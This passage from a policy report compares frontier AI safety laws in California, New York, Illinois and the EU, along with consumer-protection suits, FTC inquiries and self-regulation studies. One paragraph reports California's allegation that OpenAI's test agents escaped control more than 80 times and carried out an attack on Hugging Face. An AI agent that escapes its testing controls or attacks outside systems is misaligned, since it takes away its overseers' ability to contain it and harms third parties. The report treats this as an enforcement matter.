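Signatories of the safety chapter write a framework, as in California, but they also promise to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable under criteria set in advance. They generally have to bring in independent evaluators, and they send their frameworks and risk reports to the EU's AI Office. They can still revise their frameworks, but they have to send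 the new versions to the AI Office, which can question them.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Safety chapter of the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published 10 July 2025; the AI Act's duties began on 2 August 2025 |
| Must the company follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signs |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
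| Independent assessment | Company describes its use of third parties | Similar to California | Generally required, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

The EU has a much better chance of making a breach unprofitable, because it could fine a company $900 million if its annual turnover were $30 billion. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model. But the act gave the Commission these powers over general-purpose AI only from 2 August 2026, so there is little record of how it will use them.

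Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires independent audits of AI companies' safety practices, a safeguard that California had dropped. Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) reports that no other American jurisdiction requires such audits. Laws like this have some conservative support. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favors light regulation, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point.

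### When a safety promise is a deceptive statement

A state can act against a company that misrepresents its safety work without an AI law, because consumer protection law already forbids deceptive commercial statements. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the main federal version of that law, considers a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead people who interpret it reasonably and if it matters to their decisions.

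If a company tells customers that it monitors every test of a dangerous model around the clock but leaves tests unattended at weekends, it might have deceived a business that relied on the claim when choosing a supplier. A statement that the company "intends" to monitor its tests is harder to challenge, because an intention can be sincere and later change. As with SB 53, a company can avoid most of the risk by announcing that it has dropped the promise.

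The FTC's case against Facebook shows that a duty under this kind of law can outlast a change of president. In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had deceived users about their privacy, and accepted an order not to misrepresent its practices. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can fine one for breaking such an order, and in 2019 it fined Facebook $5 billion for doing so. Barack Obama was president when the FTC issued the order, and Trump was in his first term when it imposed the fine.

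California is now trying something similar with OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August 2026, subpoenaed the company in late September and sued it on 16 November. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, but missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that the company learned of the attack only from Hugging Face, broke its own internal policies and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

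OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It said it had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. These steps may persuade a judge that less needs to change, but they do not address the claim that the earlier assurances were misleading. No court has ruled on the allegations.

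The older laws could be more powerful than SB 53. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. California's unfair competition law also allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so a court that counted each of 1,000 misled users as a separate violation could impose up to $2.5 million.

These cases do not depend on which party controls Washington, and attorneys general from both parties have brought them. Florida's James Uthmeier, a Republican, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman under the state's deceptive practices law in June, five months before Bonta, a Democrat, sued. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026) describes that case as the first by a state against the company. The Florida case concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, so it will not settle whether a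 promise about internal tests can deceive the public.

### The FTC's inquiries in 2026

CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design.

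The inquiries show that the FTC considers AI companies' safety conduct a possible consumer protection matter. An agency can issue subpoenas without accusing a company of anything, so the inquiries do not prove that anyone broke the law. The FTC has not publicly identified a safety promise that it believes either company broke.

The FTC's inquiries may be politically motivated. Trump dismissed the agency's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and Anthropic has been in open conflict with his administration. But OpenAI also received a subpoena, and it would be an odd target if the agency were merely rewarding Trump's supporters and punishing his opponents, since OpenAI's president had given heavily to Trump's super PAC. The FTC's reliance on presidential appointees is still a weakness, because a future president could abandon the inquiries or use them more selectively.

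### What happens to promises without enforcement

Studies of pollution control offer better data than the AI cases on whether enforcement changes what companies do. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined Responsible Care, a program that the main US chemical industry association began in 1989. A few years earlier, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Members of the program promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and emergency planning. During the study period, the association had no outside inspectors and did not expel members for failing to follow the codes.

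King and Lenox used the government's inventory of toxic emissions to follow about 3,600 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Emissions fell across the industry, but members improved more slowly than non-members after the program began. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit penalties. Companies may have joined for the reputation and left the effort to others. However, members tended to be larger and better known, and statistical controls can't remove every such difference.

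The chemical study measured what the plants released. Nobody has an equivalent measure for AI safety, and the scores for the 2023 White House commitments measured only what companies published.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when companies carry out promises to police themselves. Their data cover American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some of these had reported their own violations to the Environmental Protection Agency and committed to self-policing, in return for lower penalties. Three conditions affected whether facilities followed through:

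- They were more likely to do so if regulators closely monitored them and their competitors.
- They were also more likely to do so if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions.
- Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to do so.

The benefit of monitoring competitors supports Anthropic's argument that a company has trouble keeping a costly promise alone. The finding on threats complicates the testing-pledge example, in which a stronger threat always makes a company more likely to keep its promise. A threat may instead bring in companies that will promise whatever makes it go away, a drawback that regular inspection does not have.

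AI companies' pledges have less legal backing than those of the facilities in the second study, which were subject to the Clean Air Act whether or not they made a pledge. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement. California's SB 53 provides for fines but not routine inspections, so on this evidence Illinois's audits may change behavior more than California's penalties, if the auditors are independent.

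### Whether the laws survive a change of government

A legal duty helps only if the next government cannot easily remove it. The first serious attempt to suspend state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium in the budget bill that the House passed in May 2025, four months after Trump returned to office. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, although Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House. Republican senators evidently did not want to stop their own states from regulating AI, or did not want to vote publicly to do so.

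Supporters then tried to add preemption, a federal rule that overrides state law, to the annual defense bill. Thirty-six state attorneys general from both parties objected in a letter described in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Congress left the provision out.

Trump instead signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission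 (FCC) to look for ways to override state rules.

The order could not repeal SB 53, because a federal rule overrides a state law only if Congress has passed a statute that does so or has given an agency the power to do it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy group, has contested every federal attempt at preemption since the order. EPIC argues that no agency has this power over state AI laws. California also opposed the FCC's inquiry.

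State safety laws spread despite the order. California's SB 53 took effect three weeks later, New York completed its law in March 2026, and Illinois enacted its own in July. The threat of lawsuits or lost money did not stop these three states, which had gone furthest, though it may have discouraged others. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Massachusetts and Michigan, and a Republican introduced the Michigan bill.

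Courts could still weaken these laws. xAI has sued to block a different California statute, which requires companies to summarize their training data. According to Sokhansanj, the company argues that the requirement unconstitutionally takes its trade secrets and forces it to speak. The first argument would be harder to use against SB 53, which lets companies redact trade secrets, but the second could apply to any law that requires a company to publish its safety plans. OpenAI and Anthropic complied with the training data law instead of suing.

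### One national standard

The companies favor a national standard, arguing that they release one model for the whole country and cannot sensibly build 50 versions. Small firms would struggle most to follow conflicting rules, and federal testers can use classified information about weapons that a state office is unlikely to have. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal calls for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the main state laws, including Illinois's, into federal law and then preempt the states (summarized in Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

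The states reply that they acted because Congress had not. Bonta and the other attorneys general argued that AI poses serious risks, especially to children, and that states need to be free to use existing laws and write new ones. Congress has repeatedly failed to act, which gives their argument some force. The complaint about 50 conflicting rules also applies less to frontier safety than to AI in general, because New York rewrote its law to resemble California's. A company can meet both states' reporting deadlines by following the shorter one.

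The most developed federal proposal is the draft Great American AI Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft's rules for frontier models closely follow the state laws. A safety group told Roll Call that the plan does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

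Congress has not enacted a national standard. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects differing state laws to continue after the midterms but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight. Democrats cannot pass a standard without Republican help, so preemption of state laws is the concession they are most likely to have to offer. The effect of preemption on safety promises would depend on what replaced the state laws. A federal version of SB 53 that overrode Illinois's law would extend the duty to follow a framework to companies nationwide, but it would remove the only American requirement for an independent audit.
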